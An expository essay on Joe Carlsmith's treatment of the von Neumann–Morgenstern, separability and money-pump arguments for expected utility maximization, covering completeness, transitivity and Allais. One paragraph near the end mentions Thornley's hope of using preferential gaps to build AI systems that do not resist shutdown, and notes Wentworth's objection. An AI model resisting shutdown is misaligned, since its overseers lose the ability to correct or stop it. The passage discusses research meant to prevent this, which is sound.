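# Joe Carlsmith on the von Neumann–Morgenstern and separability arguments for maximizing expected utility

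## Carlsmith's essay and the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

Expected utility theory is the standard account of how a rational agent chooses when it is unsure what its choices will lead to. Each possible outcome has a utility, a number for how good the agent takes it to be. An option's expected utility is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by that outcome's probability. Expected utility maximization is choosing the option with the highest expected utility, or choosing as if one did. Defenders of the theory don't expect people to calculate expected utilities for everyday choices. The best-known argument for maximizing expected utility is a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in the 1940s. In March 2022 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith explained that theorem and two other arguments for the same conclusion in "VNM,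 separability, and more", the third of his four essays on expected utility.

Carlsmith's running example is a choice between saving one life for certain and taking a 1% chance of saving 1,000 lives. For an agent who values every life equally, so that saving 1,000 is a thousand times as good as saving one, the sure rescue has an expected utility of 1 and the gamble has 0.01 × 1,000 = 10. Expected utility maximization therefore favours the gamble, even though it has a 99% chance of saving nobody. Carlsmith calls this "predictably losing". He still thinks the gamble is the right choice, and in the essays he tries to see why.

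### Why the long run is not enough

The quick defence is that gambles like this save more people over time. It relies on the law of large numbers, by which the share of independent trials in which something happens gets very close to its probability when there are many trials. Schwarz's textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* gives the example of a fair coin tossed 1,000 times, where the chance of getting between 45% and 55% tails is 0.999. So an agent who faced the rescue choice a great many times, with independent outcomes, could be almost certain of saving about ten times as many people by always gambling.

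The long-run argument needs a very large number of gambles, though. After a hundred gambles at 1%, there is still a 37% chance of having saved nobody, and the argument doesn't apply to an agent who chooses only once. Carlsmith gives careers as an example of a choice that people make only a few times. The gambles may also not be independent. If the 1% chance depends on whether some particular digits of pi are all odd, every repetition has the same result. Schwarz describes a case in which repetition makes matters worse. An investor puts everything into a start-up with a 20% chance of a tenfold return, and does this ten times in a row. Each round doubles the investor's expected money, but the chance of ending up bankrupt is above 99.9999%.

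Carlsmith defends the gamble more directly in his second essay, *On expected utility, part 2*. He supposes that 1,000 people are drowning and that the sure rescue saves one of them at random. Each person then has a 0.1% chance of living under the sure rescue and a 1% chance under the gamble, so they would all want the gamble. I find it hard to see how a rescuer could answer them. But the argument needs a group of people whose chances all improve together, so it doesn't help someone choosing between two jobs.

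The theorems are more general. They show that anyone whose choices meet certain conditions chooses as if maximizing expected utility, whatever the choices are about and however few there are. Carlsmith complains that people usually list the axioms, debate them, and then state the result, leaving the proof as a black box. He was considering staking large parts of his life on long shots, and he worried that taking a theorem on trust would amount to a kind of coercion, in which he obeyed scary mathematics for fear of being silly. He therefore sketches the proofs informally.

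Carlsmith's first argument for maximizing expected utility uses the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem. The second starts from separability, the condition that the ranking of what happens in some places, times or states does not depend on what happens in the others. The third, from the philosopher Martin Peterson, takes the utilities as given. All three also take the probabilities as given, which is reasonable for coins and urns. It is less so for the mountaineer in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015), who has weather statistics for the region but must still judge whether they fit the day of the climb. Carlsmith leaves the case for having probabilities at all to his fourth essay.

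### Choosing from outside the world

Carlsmith presents the theorem through a thought experiment set in heaven. God is deciding which world to create from a finite menu, and he offers the chooser pairs of lotteries. Each lottery yields one of several worlds with known probabilities, which God can set to any value with a spinning wheel. A(p)B is the lottery that gives A with probability p and B otherwise, and a world offered with certainty also counts as a lottery. The chooser may send a ghost to inspect the worlds and may think for as long as it likes. If the chooser is indifferent, God flips a coin. If it refuses to choose, God throws both lotteries to his dog Fido and creates whichever one Fido drools on more.

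Neither God nor the chooser belongs to any of the worlds, and once the choice is over, neither will ever have existed. The act of choosing is therefore not part of what is chosen. In ordinary life the two get mixed up. A person may want to stay at home when the alternative is Rome, but feel like a coward for staying at home when the alternative is mountaineering. From heaven these are two different worlds, one where the person feels like a coward and one where they don't, and the chooser can rank them separately. Nerves before a gamble and regret after it also belong in the description of the world if they matter.

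The setting also excludes cases in which the event that settles the gamble changes what the prize is worth. Carlsmith imagines someone who has just eaten a sandwich with a 50% chance of being poisoned. This person should much rather win $10 million if the sandwich was safe than if it was deadly, although the two possibilities are equally likely. When the prizes are whole worlds, "rich and alive" and "rich and dead" are different prizes, and God's wheel doesn't affect how good either one is.

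Carlsmith admits a drawback to this approach. Every actual choice happens inside a world, so a person who wants to apply the theorem has to redescribe ordinary options as lotteries over complete worlds and then have preferences about those lotteries.

The proof also needs an assumption that the notation leaves implicit. A lottery whose prizes are lotteries is treated as equivalent to the simple lottery with the same overall chances, so it makes no difference whether the outcome is settled by one random draw or two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats this as a technical assumption, while Schwarz lists it as a fifth axiom, called Reduction.

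### The four axioms

Write A ≽ B for "A is at least as good as B". The chooser prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. It is indifferent, written A ~ B, when both hold. The axioms cover all lotteries A, B and C:

1. Completeness: A ≽ B or B ≽ A, or both.
2. Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.
3. Independence: for any probability p above 0, A ≽ B if and only if A(p)C ≽ B(p)C.
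4. Continuity: if A ≻ B and B ≻ C, there are probabilities p and q, both strictly between 0 and 1, such that A(p)C ≻ B and B ≻ A(q)C.

Together, the first two axioms mean that the chooser can rank all lotteries in a single order, with ties allowed. Under independence, if the chooser prefers a world of puppies to a world of mud, it also prefers a 30% chance of puppies to a 30% chance of mud when the other 70% is a world of flowers in both cases, whatever it thinks of flowers. Under continuity, if the chooser prefers puppies to flowers and flowers to mud, it will give up certain flowers for a gamble between puppies and mud if the chance of mud is small enough, but will keep the flowers if the chance of puppies is small enough.

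Carlsmith states transitivity and independence in terms of strict preference. This makes no difference to independence as long as completeness holds, but it does matter for transitivity. An example adapted from Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) shows why. A coffee drinker is indifferent between one lump of sugar and two, and between two and three, because he can't taste the difference, but he can tell three from one and prefers three. These preferences satisfy the strict version of transitivity, since they contain no chain of strict preferences, but no utility function can represent them. One lump would need the same utility as two, and two the same as three, yet three would need a higher utility than one.

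The other axioms don't close the gap. An agent could prefer one lottery to another only when the first has the higher expected score on both of two separate scales, such as beauty and happiness, and treat every other pair as a tie. This agent would meet all four axioms in their strict wording but have no utility function. The "at least as good as" wording rules out such agents.

Arguments for the axioms often rely on money pumps, which are series of offers that lead an agent to pay for something it could have kept for free. Gustafsson requires that the agent know the offers in advance, because losing money to someone who knows more than you do isn't necessarily irrational.

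### The theorem and its proof

With a finite menu of worlds, an agent's preferences over lotteries meet the four axioms if and only if there is a function u, assigning a real number to every lottery, such that

- A ≽ B if and only if u(A) ≥ u(B), and
- u(A(p)B) = p × u(A) + (1 − p) × u(B).

The first property means that the agent always chooses the option with the higher number, and the second means that the number for a lottery is its expected utility. The function is also almost unique, since any other function u′ with both properties has the form u′(A) = c × u(A) + d, where c is a positive number and d is any number. Temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit are related in the same way. A result like this, which proves that preferences meeting stated conditions can be described by a certain sort of utility function, is called a representation theorem.

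The proof constructs u directly. Carlsmith gives an informal version, and the lecture notes in MIT OpenCourseWare's *Decision Making under Risk* give a similar proof with more of the algebra. The proof starts by picking a best world, O, and a worst world, W. Completeness and transitivity guarantee that a finite menu has both. If the agent is indifferent between O and W, it is indifferent between everything, and u can be constant. Otherwise, the proof sets u(O) = 1 and u(W) = 0. In Carlsmith's example the menu is puppies, frogs, flowers and mud, from best to worst, so puppies get 1 and mud gets 0.

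The next step is to use independence to show that, of two lotteries between O and W, the one with the higher chance of O is better. For example, one lottery might give a 90% chance of puppies and another a 50% chance, with mud otherwise. We can arrange them on God's wheel so that both give puppies on the same 50% of it and both give mud on the same 10%. On the remaining 40%, the first gives puppies and the second gives mud. Independence lets us ignore the 60% where they agree, so the first lottery is better because puppies are better than mud.

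Let A be any world strictly between O and W. As the chance of O rises from 0 to 1, the mixture of O and W starts out worse than A, ends up better than A, and by the previous step never gets worse along the way. So there is a boundary chance p, below which the mixture is worse than A and above which it is better. Carlsmith skips the short proof that the mixture at p is exactly as good as A, which is where the argument uses continuity. If O(p)W were better than A, then by continuity a mixture with slightly more W would still be better than A, so the boundary would be lower than p. If O(p)W were worse than A, a mixture with slightly more O would still be worse, so the boundary would be higher than p. By completeness, the two must therefore be equally good, A ~ O(p)W. No other chance of O gives a tie with A, since a higher chance of O is always strictly better.

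The utility of an outcome A is the probability p at which the agent is indifferent between A for certain and a lottery that gives the best outcome with probability p and the worst outcome otherwise. In Carlsmith's example, puppies are the best outcome and mud is the worst. The agent is indifferent between frogs for certain and an 80% chance of puppies with mud otherwise, so u(frogs) = 0.8. The agent is also indifferent between flowers for certain and a 10% chance of puppies with mud otherwise, so u(flowers) = 0.1.

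Suppose a lottery gives a 30% chance of frogs and a 70% chance of flowers. By independence, the agent can swap frogs for the equally good mixture of puppies and mud, and then do the same for flowers, without making the lottery better or worse. By transitivity, the lottery after both swaps is as good as the original. It is a lottery over lotteries whose only final prizes are puppies and mud, and the overall chance of puppies is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.31. Reduction requires the agent to treat it as a plain 31% chance of puppies. So the original lottery has a utility of 0.31, which is the expected utility of its prizes. The same steps work for any available lottery.

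The numbers also give the right ranking. Every lottery ties with some mixture of O and W, so by transitivity any two lotteries rank the same way as their mixtures, and a mixture with a higher chance of O ranks higher. For example, the frogs-and-flowers lottery, at 0.31, ranks just above a lottery with a 30% chance of puppies and a 70% chance of mud.

To show uniqueness, suppose u′ is another function with both properties. Then A ~ O(p)W gives u′(A) = p × u′(O) + (1 − p) × u′(W). Since p is u(A), this means u′(A) = c × u(A) + d, where c is u′(O) − u′(W) and d is u′(W). Other transformations fail even if they keep the worlds in order. For instance, replacing each world's utility with its square root raises flowers from 0.1 to about 0.32 and leaves puppies and mud unchanged. Flowers for certain would then rank above a 20% chance of puppies, but the original agent prefers the 20% chance.

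The converse, that anyone who maximizes the expectation of some u meets all four axioms, can be checked by arithmetic. Li (2025), in *From Axioms to Algorithms*, wrote out the construction of u and the uniqueness result in Lean 4, a language in which a computer checks each step of a proof. Anyone who rejects the conclusion has to reject an axiom or part of the set-up.

### What the numbers mean

The utilities come from the agent's preferences. A u(frogs) of 0.8 means only that this agent would trade frogs for an 80% chance of puppies and no less. Another agent could have a u(frogs) of 0.2 and also satisfy the axioms. Carlsmith makes this clear in *On expected utility, part 2* with the example of a gardener deciding whether to take a walk or stay in and guard the garden against deer. If a walk with the garden intact has utility 1, staying in has 0.9, and a walk with the garden ruined has 0,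 the gardener should go out when the chance of deer is below 10%. The 0.9 has to come from the gardener's preferences because no theorem supplies it.

The same goes for the two rescues. If saving nobody has a utility of 0 and saving 1,000 people has a utility of 1, the sure rescue is better than the gamble whenever saving one person has a utility above 0.01. An agent who assigns it 0.02 breaks none of the four axioms. To conclude that the gamble is ten times better, Carlsmith needs the further premise that saving 1,000 lives is a thousand times as good as saving one, which is an ethical claim. The axioms do require the agent's choices to be consistent with one another. An agent who assigns 0.02 must prefer the sure rescue to a 1.5% chance of saving the thousand, prefer a 3% chance of saving the thousand to the sure rescue, and be indifferent between a 50% chance of saving the one and a 1%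 chance of saving the thousand.

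## Must every two options be ranked? Completeness and transitivity

Completeness requires an agent to rank any two lotteries or count them as equally good. Carlsmith's main argument for it is a money pump. Suppose an agent prefers A+ to A but can't rank either of them against B. If it is willing to swap options it can't rank, it will swap A+ for B, then B for A, and then pay a dollar to trade A for A+, which leaves it with the option it started with and one dollar less.

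The agent could avoid this by never swapping between options it can't rank. Carlsmith replies that it would then miss free improvements. Starting with A, it could swap to B and then to A+, but it would refuse the first swap. He grants that more complicated rules about foresight and commitment might help, and most of the debate has been about them.

Carlsmith also gives an argument that doesn't depend on losing money. In the heaven story, if the chooser refuses to choose, God lets his dog, Fido, decide. Someone who is indifferent has no reason to mind. But defenders of incompleteness say that being unable to compare two worlds isn't indifference, and Carlsmith asks why they would then let a dog decide. He thinks this is needlessly passive, though he doesn't expect to convince them. His criticism seems to me to fit people who refuse to choose better than people who have no ranking, because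 a chooser can pick one of two worlds without thinking it is at least as good as the other.

### Gaps and ties

The same point undermines a common argument for completeness, which *Constructive Decision Theory* (2009) quotes as "people, in the end, make choices", because those choices can be arbitrary. The paper lists the decision theorists Leonard Savage and Robert Aumann among those who have argued that rationality doesn't require completeness.

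The philosopher Elliott Thornley uses small improvements to tell the two attitudes apart. Someone choosing between two pots of ten dollars each is indifferent, and adding a dollar to either pot makes them prefer it. Someone choosing between a Fabergé egg and their long-lost wedding album may prefer neither, and still prefer neither when the egg comes with an extra dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap. If they were indifferent both times, the egg would be exactly as good as the album, and the album exactly as good as the egg plus a dollar. By transitivity, the extra dollar would then be worth nothing.

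This test depends on other assumptions about rational preference, including transitivity. In *Small amendment arguments*, van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens (2025) work out the exact conditions under which such arguments reveal incompleteness. They conclude that the arguments need not reveal any problem for rational choice.

An agent can fail to compare two options without having a gap in its preferences. *Constructive Decision Theory* mentions lack of time, the computation required and unclear descriptions of the options as possible reasons. Carlsmith's heaven removes these obstacles, since the chooser can inspect the worlds for as long as it likes. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson doesn't count such failures as gaps either. He compares a complete set of preferences to a calculator, which doesn't store every sum but can work out any of them. The hard case is an agent that has finished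 comparing two worlds and still doesn't rank them.

The earlier agent, which prefers one lottery to another only if it scores higher on both beauty and happiness, is an example. Suppose A scores 2 on beauty and 2 on happiness, B scores 3 and 0, and C scores 1 and 1. The agent prefers A to C. It has no preference between B and either of the others, because B scores higher on beauty but lower on happiness.

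It is now easy to check that this agent meets the axioms as Carlsmith words them, if we call its gaps indifference:

- Completeness holds trivially, because "indifferent" now covers every pair without a preference.
- Transitivity of strict preference holds, because if one lottery beats a second on both standards, and the second beats a third on both, the first beats the third on both.
- Independence holds, because mixing in the same chance of a third lottery doesn't change which of two lotteries scores higher on either standard.
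- Continuity holds, because a small enough change in the probabilities can't reverse a lead on either standard.

Yet no utility function fits these preferences, just as none fits the coffee drinker's. We can see where the proof fails by adding a world O that scores (4, 4) and a world W that scores (0, 0). A mixture with a chance p of O scores (4p, 4p), which is worse than A when p is below 0.5 and better when p is above 0.5, so A gets a utility of 0.5. But the mixture is better than B only when p is above 0.75, and it is never worse than B. The agent is therefore "indifferent" between B and every mixture from p = 0 to p = 0.75, so the proof does not give B a single utility.

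The proof also requires indifference to be transitive, and this agent's isn't. If we treat the pairs it doesn't rank as ties, its preferences are complete but not fully transitive; if we don't, they are transitive but incomplete. To rule the agent out, Carlsmith needs an argument that it is irrational to have two standards and no fixed way to trade one off against the other.

### Whether gaps cost anything

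In 1997, the philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a simple money pump for such agents. Someone who owns the egg learns that they can swap it for the album, and then swap the album for the egg minus a dollar. They don't prefer the egg to the album, so they may make the first swap. If they also don't prefer the album to the egg minus a dollar, they may make the second, which leaves them with the egg they started with and one dollar less.

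But their preferences don't force them to accept both. In 2023 Thornley proposed that agents with gaps follow a policy of never choosing an option worse than one they have already turned down. Someone who has given up the egg will then refuse the egg minus a dollar and keep the album. This doesn't go against their preferences, because they didn't prefer the egg minus a dollar to the album.

Thornley argues that this is true in general if the agent knows the offers in advance, can predict its later choices and has transitive strict preferences. Suppose it turns down X to choose between Y and Z. It wouldn't have done so if both were worse than X. If Y is worse than X, the policy requires it to take Z. This would go against its preferences only if Z were worse than Y. But then, by transitivity, Z would also be worse than X, and the agent wouldn't have turned down X.

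The policy also stops Carlsmith's pump, since an agent that has given up A+ won't later accept A. But it doesn't guarantee that an agent starting with A will take the free route to A+. To guarantee that, the agent has to compare whole plans, as it does under a rule devised by Sami Petersen. The agent discards any plan that is worse than another available plan, along with any plan exactly as good as a discarded one. It may follow any remaining plan, as long as it never switches to one that was worse than another when judged from an earlier point. This rules out keeping A, because a plan that leads to A+ is available.

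Petersen proved that agents who follow this rule never accept a sure loss or pass up a sure gain that they could have foreseen, so incomplete preferences don't by themselves lead to losses. The result holds when chance events affect the offers, both for agents that make a fresh plan at every step and for agents that reason backwards from their last choice. For agents that replan at every step, the proof also assumes that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what they intend to do after it. The theorems require only that no circle of "at least as good as" comparisons contains a strict preference, which is a weaker condition than full transitivity.

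One reply is that these agents avoid losses by completing their preferences. After swapping the egg for the album, the agent refuses the egg minus a dollar, just as if it preferred the album. Thornley accepts that this could eventually make the agent's preferences complete in practice, but only once it has turned down a wide enough range of options, which might take a very long time or never happen.

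Petersen thinks the reply confuses what an agent chose with what it was willing to choose. An agent offered A, A+ and B might take either A+ or B. An observer who described it as indifferent between the two would predict that it takes B+ when offered A+, B and an improved B+, but it might just as well take A+. Petersen also proved a limit on how far the rule can narrow an agent's choices when unexpected offers come up. If the offers bring no new options, the agent's choices stay as open as before. If they bring new ones, and the options fall into groups that can be ranked internally but not against each other, the rule never forces a choice between the best options of different groups.

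### Whether past options matter

Gustafsson rejects policies like Thornley's. He has argued for completeness in *Money-Pump Arguments* and in a 2025 paper, "A behavioural money-pump argument for completeness". The book's argument relies on what he calls Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that whether an option is rational depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on what it could have had earlier. For someone choosing between the album and the egg minus a dollar, the original egg is gone, and Gustafsson treats its loss as a sunk cost. Since they prefer neither remaining option to the other, either choice is rational under this principle.

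He still thinks something has gone wrong if the person ends up with the egg minus a dollar. He argues that a series of choices can't be irrational unless one of the choices is, at least when the agent's preferences are rational. The second choice was fine, so the mistake must have been giving up the egg. He adds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the agent does later, so giving up the egg was a mistake even if the person then keeps the album. More generally, agents with gaps shouldn't give up an option if they might later end up with a worse version of it and can't end up with anything they prefer to it.

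This precaution protects the agent from Chang's pump, but Gustafsson uses it to build another. Suppose the gap between the egg and the album is wide enough to absorb two dollars. The owner of the egg knows that they will get up to four offers, and that accepting any of them ends the series:

1. Keep the egg and pay $1.
2. Keep the egg and pay $2.
3. Swap the egg for the album.
4. Swap the egg for the album and pay $1.

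Someone who refuses all four offers keeps the egg for free. But if they reason backwards, they start with the fourth offer, which they might accept or refuse. Refusing the third could therefore leave them with the album minus a dollar and can't get them anything they prefer to the album, so, following the precaution, they take the album. At the second, they are in effect choosing between the egg minus $2 and the album, and again might choose either. Refusing the first could therefore leave them with the egg minus $2 and can't get them anything they prefer to the egg minus $1, so they pay the dollar.

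Thornley's policy also blocks this pump. Someone who has turned down the album for free won't pay a dollar for it, so they can safely refuse every offer and keep the egg. Gustafsson considers a similar defence, on which agents must stick to their plans unless they prefer not to. He agrees that it would block his argument, but objects that it can't explain why changing course would be irrational. The reason not to plan on buying the album for a dollar was that it was available for free, and by the fourth offer it no longer is.

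*Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* makes a related objection to Gustafsson's case against cyclic preferences, but it overstates what he assumes. Gustafsson's agents can remember their past options, but he thinks those options give them no reason to choose differently now.

I think Thornley has the stronger argument. An agent that prefers neither option needs some way to pick, and remembering what it has turned down is an easy way to avoid paying for nothing. Gustafsson's precaution rules out swapping the egg for the album even for someone who is certain they will keep the album, although they lose nothing by their own standards. There can also be good reasons for a policy that aren't reasons for any single choice. *Choosing how to choose* gives the example of agents who use a set of probability functions instead of one. Under certain conditions, it is a mistake for them to settle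 unranked choices at random instead of coordinating them. Someone who accepts Decision-Tree Separability will still regard the options already turned down as a sunk cost, but without that principle the money pumps don't establish completeness.

Whether rationality requires completeness is a separate question from whether advanced AI systems will have complete preferences. Thornley was mainly disputing the claim that they will. Some writers on AI safety have cited "coherence theorems", which supposedly prove that any agent who can't be described as maximizing expected utility is liable to choose a strategy that is worse than another by its own lights. Thornley points out that no such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem isn't about worse strategies, and money-pump arguments need extra assumptions that an AI might not meet. He hopes to use preferential gaps to build AI systems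 that don't resist being shut down. The AI researcher John Wentworth objects that how a system behaves once it has picked a plan matters for this purpose, not which other plans it was willing to pick. That could be a serious problem for the proposal even if Petersen is right about rationality. Carlsmith's series leaves the AI question aside.

### Preferences that go in a circle

The case for transitivity is stronger, at least for strict preferences. An agent that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A will pay for a series of trades that leaves it with the option it started with. If it is offered all three at once, it will prefer another option to whichever one it picks. Carlsmith also says that such an agent isn't steering the world in any direction.

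Preferences among home, Rome and mountaineering can seem reasonable even when they form a circle. Someone might prefer mountaineering to home because staying home would be cowardly, Rome to mountaineering because Rome is cultured, and home to Rome because they don't like holidays. Carlsmith again answers that home with cowardice and home without it are different worlds, so the preferences don't form a circle.

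This answer would excuse any circular preferences if we could divide up outcomes however we liked. Someone who paid to trade apples for oranges, oranges for bananas and bananas for apples could say that they prefer apples later to apples now. Carlsmith replies by asking whether they really do. Gustafsson's stricter test treats two outcomes as different only if it is rational to care about the difference. Cowardice counts as such a difference, but the mere fact that another trip was on offer doesn't.

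A better objection to the money pump is that the agent can foresee it. Suppose it starts with A and knows that it can swap A for C, then C for B, and then B for A minus a dollar, which it still prefers to B. It can predict that accepting the second swap would lead it to accept the third. It prefers C to A minus a dollar, so it stops at C and pays nothing.

Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, answer this objection with a different series of offers. In the version in Gustafsson's book, the agent again starts with A and gets up to three offers. The first is to pay a dollar to keep A, the second is to swap A for B, and the third is to swap A for C. Accepting any offer ends the series. The agent would accept the third offer, because it prefers C to A. The second offer is therefore a choice between B and C, and the agent would take B. That makes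 the first offer a choice between A minus a dollar and B, and the agent pays the dollar. It could have kept A for free by refusing all three offers.

Earlier pumps against agents with foresight relied on the questionable assumption that the agent would keep trusting itself to choose rationally even after it had chosen irrationally. Here the agent pays at the first step, so the argument doesn't need that assumption. Thornley's policy doesn't help, because to keep A for free the agent has to turn down C at the last offer, although it prefers C. Unlike an agent with gaps in its preferences, an agent with circular preferences can't stick to its plan without acting against a preference.

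None of this covers the coffee drinker, who prefers three lumps of sugar to one but is indifferent between two lumps and either. His preferences contain ties and no circle. Gustafsson turns them into a circle by offering three gambles on the roll of a die:

| Gamble | Roll of 1 or 2 | Roll of 3 or 4 | Roll of 5 or 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 lumps | 1 lump | 2 lumps |
| Second | 1 lump | 2 lumps | 3 lumps |
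| Third | 2 lumps | 3 lumps | 1 lump |

The first gamble is better than the second on a roll of 1 or 2, and the two are equally good on any other roll. So the drinker should prefer the first to the second. For the same reason he should prefer the second to the third, and the third to the first.

This works only if the agent judges the tied options to be equally good. If A, B and C from the two-standards example replace three lumps, two lumps and one, all three gambles have the same expected scores, (2, 1), and the agent has no preference among them. It has no reason to rank them in a circle, because it never held that B was as good as A or C. Gustafsson's argument for full transitivity therefore assumes completeness, as do his arguments for independence and continuity.

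## Separability, independence and attitudes to risk

Carlsmith's second argument keeps completeness and transitivity but replaces independence with separability. He takes it from a book by the philosopher John Broome, who credits the underlying theorem to the economist Gérard Debreu. The theorem gives conditions under which the value of a whole is the sum of the values of its parts, and it isn't limited to cases involving chance. Carlsmith thinks this generality helps explain why addition turns up so often in ethics.

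### When values add up

Carlsmith's example has three planets. The first can have mud, flowers or puppies, the second rocks, corn or cats, and the third sand, trees or ponies. An alternative is a list with one entry for each planet, such as (mud, corn, ponies). The first planet is separable if the ranking of what happens there never depends on what happens on the other two. So if the first planet is separable and (puppies, corn, sand) is better than (mud, corn, sand), puppies must also be better than mud when the other planets have cats and ponies, or anything else.

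A group of planets can be separable in the same way. A ranking is strongly separable if every group of locations is separable. It is additive if a sum of separate utility functions, one for each location, represents it:

U(x₁, x₂, x₃) = u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + u₃(x₃)

It isn't enough for each location to be separable on its own. In *Separability*, a chapter of his textbook, Schwarz describes someone looking for a flat. At £500 a month, they prefer 50 square metres in the centre to 40 by the beach, but at £400 they prefer the smaller flat by the beach. Other things being equal, they might still always prefer more space, a lower rent and a place by the beach. Size, location and price would then each be separable, but size and location together would not.

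Debreu proved in 1960 that a complete and transitive ranking is additive if and only if it is strongly separable, given at least three locations that matter and a continuity condition. The proof that an additive ranking is strongly separable is easy. Whatever two alternatives have in common adds the same amount to both sums, so it can't affect which sum is larger.

For the other direction, Carlsmith builds a common unit of value. Pick any outcome on each planet and call it 0, then pick a better outcome on the first planet and call it 1. The gap between those two outcomes is the unit:

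- On the second planet, 1 is the outcome that makes (0, 1, 0) ~ (1, 0, 0), and 2 is the outcome that makes (0, 2, 0) ~ (1, 1, 0).
- On the third planet, 1 is the outcome that makes (0, 0, 1) ~ (1, 0, 0), and 2 is the outcome that makes (0, 0, 2) ~ (1, 0, 1).
- Back on the first planet, 2 is the outcome that makes (2, 0, 0) ~ (1, 1, 0), and 3 is the outcome that makes (3, 0, 0) ~ (2, 1, 0).

By separability, the trades between the first two planets hold whatever the third planet has, and the trades between the first and third hold whatever the second has. So (1, b, c) ties with both (0, b + 1, c) and (0, b, c + 1), which must then tie with each other. That last tie compares only the second and third planets, so it still holds if we replace the 0 on the first planet with any other number. A step on the second planet is therefore always worth a step on the third. Similar reasoning covers the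 higher steps on the first planet, and the result is that a unit has the same value everywhere:

(a + 1, b, c) ~ (a, b + 1, c) ~ (a, b, c + 1)

We can now compare any two alternatives by moving units between planets. To compare (1, 5, 9) with (3, 4, 2), move one unit from the second planet to the third, which gives (1, 4, 10), and then eight units from the third to the first, which gives (9, 4, 2). This is as good as (1, 5, 9), and it differs from (3, 4, 2) only in having 9 rather than 3 on the first planet, so (1, 5, 9) is better than (3, 4, 2). The alternative with the larger total is always better, because moving units never changes the total.

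With only two locations, the theorem fails. Suppose that x in the first location and y in the second have a value of x + y + min(x, y), where min(x, y) is the smaller of the two. More is always better in either location, so each is separable. The ranking includes three ties: (1, 0) ~ (0, 1), (3, 0) ~ (1, 1) and (1, 3) ~ (0, 5). If this ranking came from adding a separate value for each location, the first two ties would make the step from 1 to 3 in the first location worth as much as the step from 0 to 1 there. The third tie would make both worth as much as the step from 3 to 5 in the second location. So (3, 3) would tie with (1, 5). But (3, 3) has a value of 9 and (1, 5) a value of 7. A third location prevents this because we can compare steps in two locations while holding the third fixed.

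Carlsmith admits several gaps in his version of the proof. It covers only whole numbers, although smaller and smaller units can approximate the rest. It also requires all the alternatives to have the same locations, and every loss to have an outcome that exactly makes up for it. A short list of outcomes, such as mud, flowers and puppies, doesn't meet this last requirement. The von Neumann–Morgenstern proof can use a short list because it measures worlds against probabilities, which can vary as finely as needed.

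### From planets to lotteries

To get from here to expected utility, Carlsmith replaces the planets with states, the possible results of God's random draw. Suppose lottery A is a coin toss between puppies and corn, and lottery B gives a 20% chance of flowers and an 80% chance of frogs. He splits both into ten equally likely states:

| | States 1–2 | States 3–5 | States 6–10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery A | Puppies | Puppies | Corn |
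| Lottery B | Flowers | Frogs | Frogs |

He then assumes that the ranking of lotteries is strongly separable across states, a condition often called the sure-thing principle. Debreu's theorem then implies that a lottery's value is the sum of ten utilities, one for each state. The states are equally likely, and God's draw doesn't affect how good a world is, so swapping the worlds in two states shouldn't make a lottery better or worse. All ten states can therefore share one utility function, u. Lottery A is worth 5u(puppies) + 5u(corn), and lottery B is worth 2u(flowers) + 8u(frogs). Dividing by ten doesn't change the ranking and gives the expected utilities, 0.5u(puppies) + 0.5u(corn) and 0.2u(flowers) + 0.8u(frogs).

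Carlsmith says this isn't an airtight proof. He assumes that splitting a lottery into finer states doesn't change its value, and that lotteries which don't divide into equal states can be approximated by ones that do.

The sure-thing principle plays the same role here as independence does in the first argument, since both require the chooser to ignore any part of God's wheel on which two lotteries agree. Someone who rejects independence therefore has the same reason to reject the second argument.

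Carlsmith's main reason for accepting independence is that a choice shouldn't depend on whether it comes before or after a coin toss. Suppose God will create flowers if the coin lands heads, and puppies or mud, whichever the chooser picks, if it lands tails. Carlsmith sees no reason for the chooser to decide differently before the toss than after seeing tails. Someone who did might pay to switch from puppies to mud before the toss, and then pay to switch back after tails.

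### Allais's choices

The best-known case against independence comes from the economist Maurice Allais. There are 100 lottery tickets, and the chooser faces two separate choices:

| | Tickets 1–89 | Tickets 90–99 | Ticket 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1M | $1M | $1M |
| First choice, risky | $1M | $5M | $0 |
| Second choice, safe | $0 | $1M | $1M |
| Second choice, risky | $0 | $5M | $0 |

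Many people take the certain million in the first choice and the 10% chance of $5 million in the second. But the two choices differ only in what tickets 1–89 pay, and within each choice those tickets pay the same whichever option is taken. By the sure-thing principle, their payoffs shouldn't affect which option people prefer.

No utilities fit these answers. Preferring the certain million means that u($1M) is greater than 0.10u($5M) + 0.89u($1M) + 0.01u($0). Subtracting 0.89u($1M) from both sides gives

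0.11u($1M) > 0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0).

Preferring the risky option in the second choice means that 0.10u($5M) + 0.90u($0) is greater than 0.11u($1M) + 0.89u($0). Subtracting 0.89u($0) from both sides shows that 0.10u($5M) + 0.01u($0) is greater than 0.11u($1M), which is the opposite of the inequality from the first choice.

Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Risk and Rationality*, a review of a book by the philosopher Lara Buchak, lists three possible responses: reject expected utility theory, call the preferences irrational, or redescribe the outcomes so that the theory allows them. Buchak rejects the theory. Her alternative starts with the utility of the worst prize and adds each possible improvement on it, weighted by a function r of the chance of doing at least that well. For three prizes with utilities u₁, u₂ and u₃, from worst to best, a lottery is worth

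u₁ + r(chance of at least the second prize) × (u₂ − u₁) + r(chance of the best prize) × (u₃ − u₂).

*Buchak on risk and rationality* (2014) explains that this is just expected utility if r(p) = p. A cautious agent might use r(p) = p² instead. If gaining $0 has a utility of 0, $1 million a utility of 1 and $5 million a utility of 2, then in the first choice the safe option is worth 1 and the risky one 0.99² + 0.1² = 0.9901. In the second, the safe option is worth 0.11² = 0.0121 and the risky one 0.1² × 2 = 0.02. The agent therefore makes the usual choices, safe first and then risky, whereas maximizing expected utility with the same utilities would favour the risky option both times.

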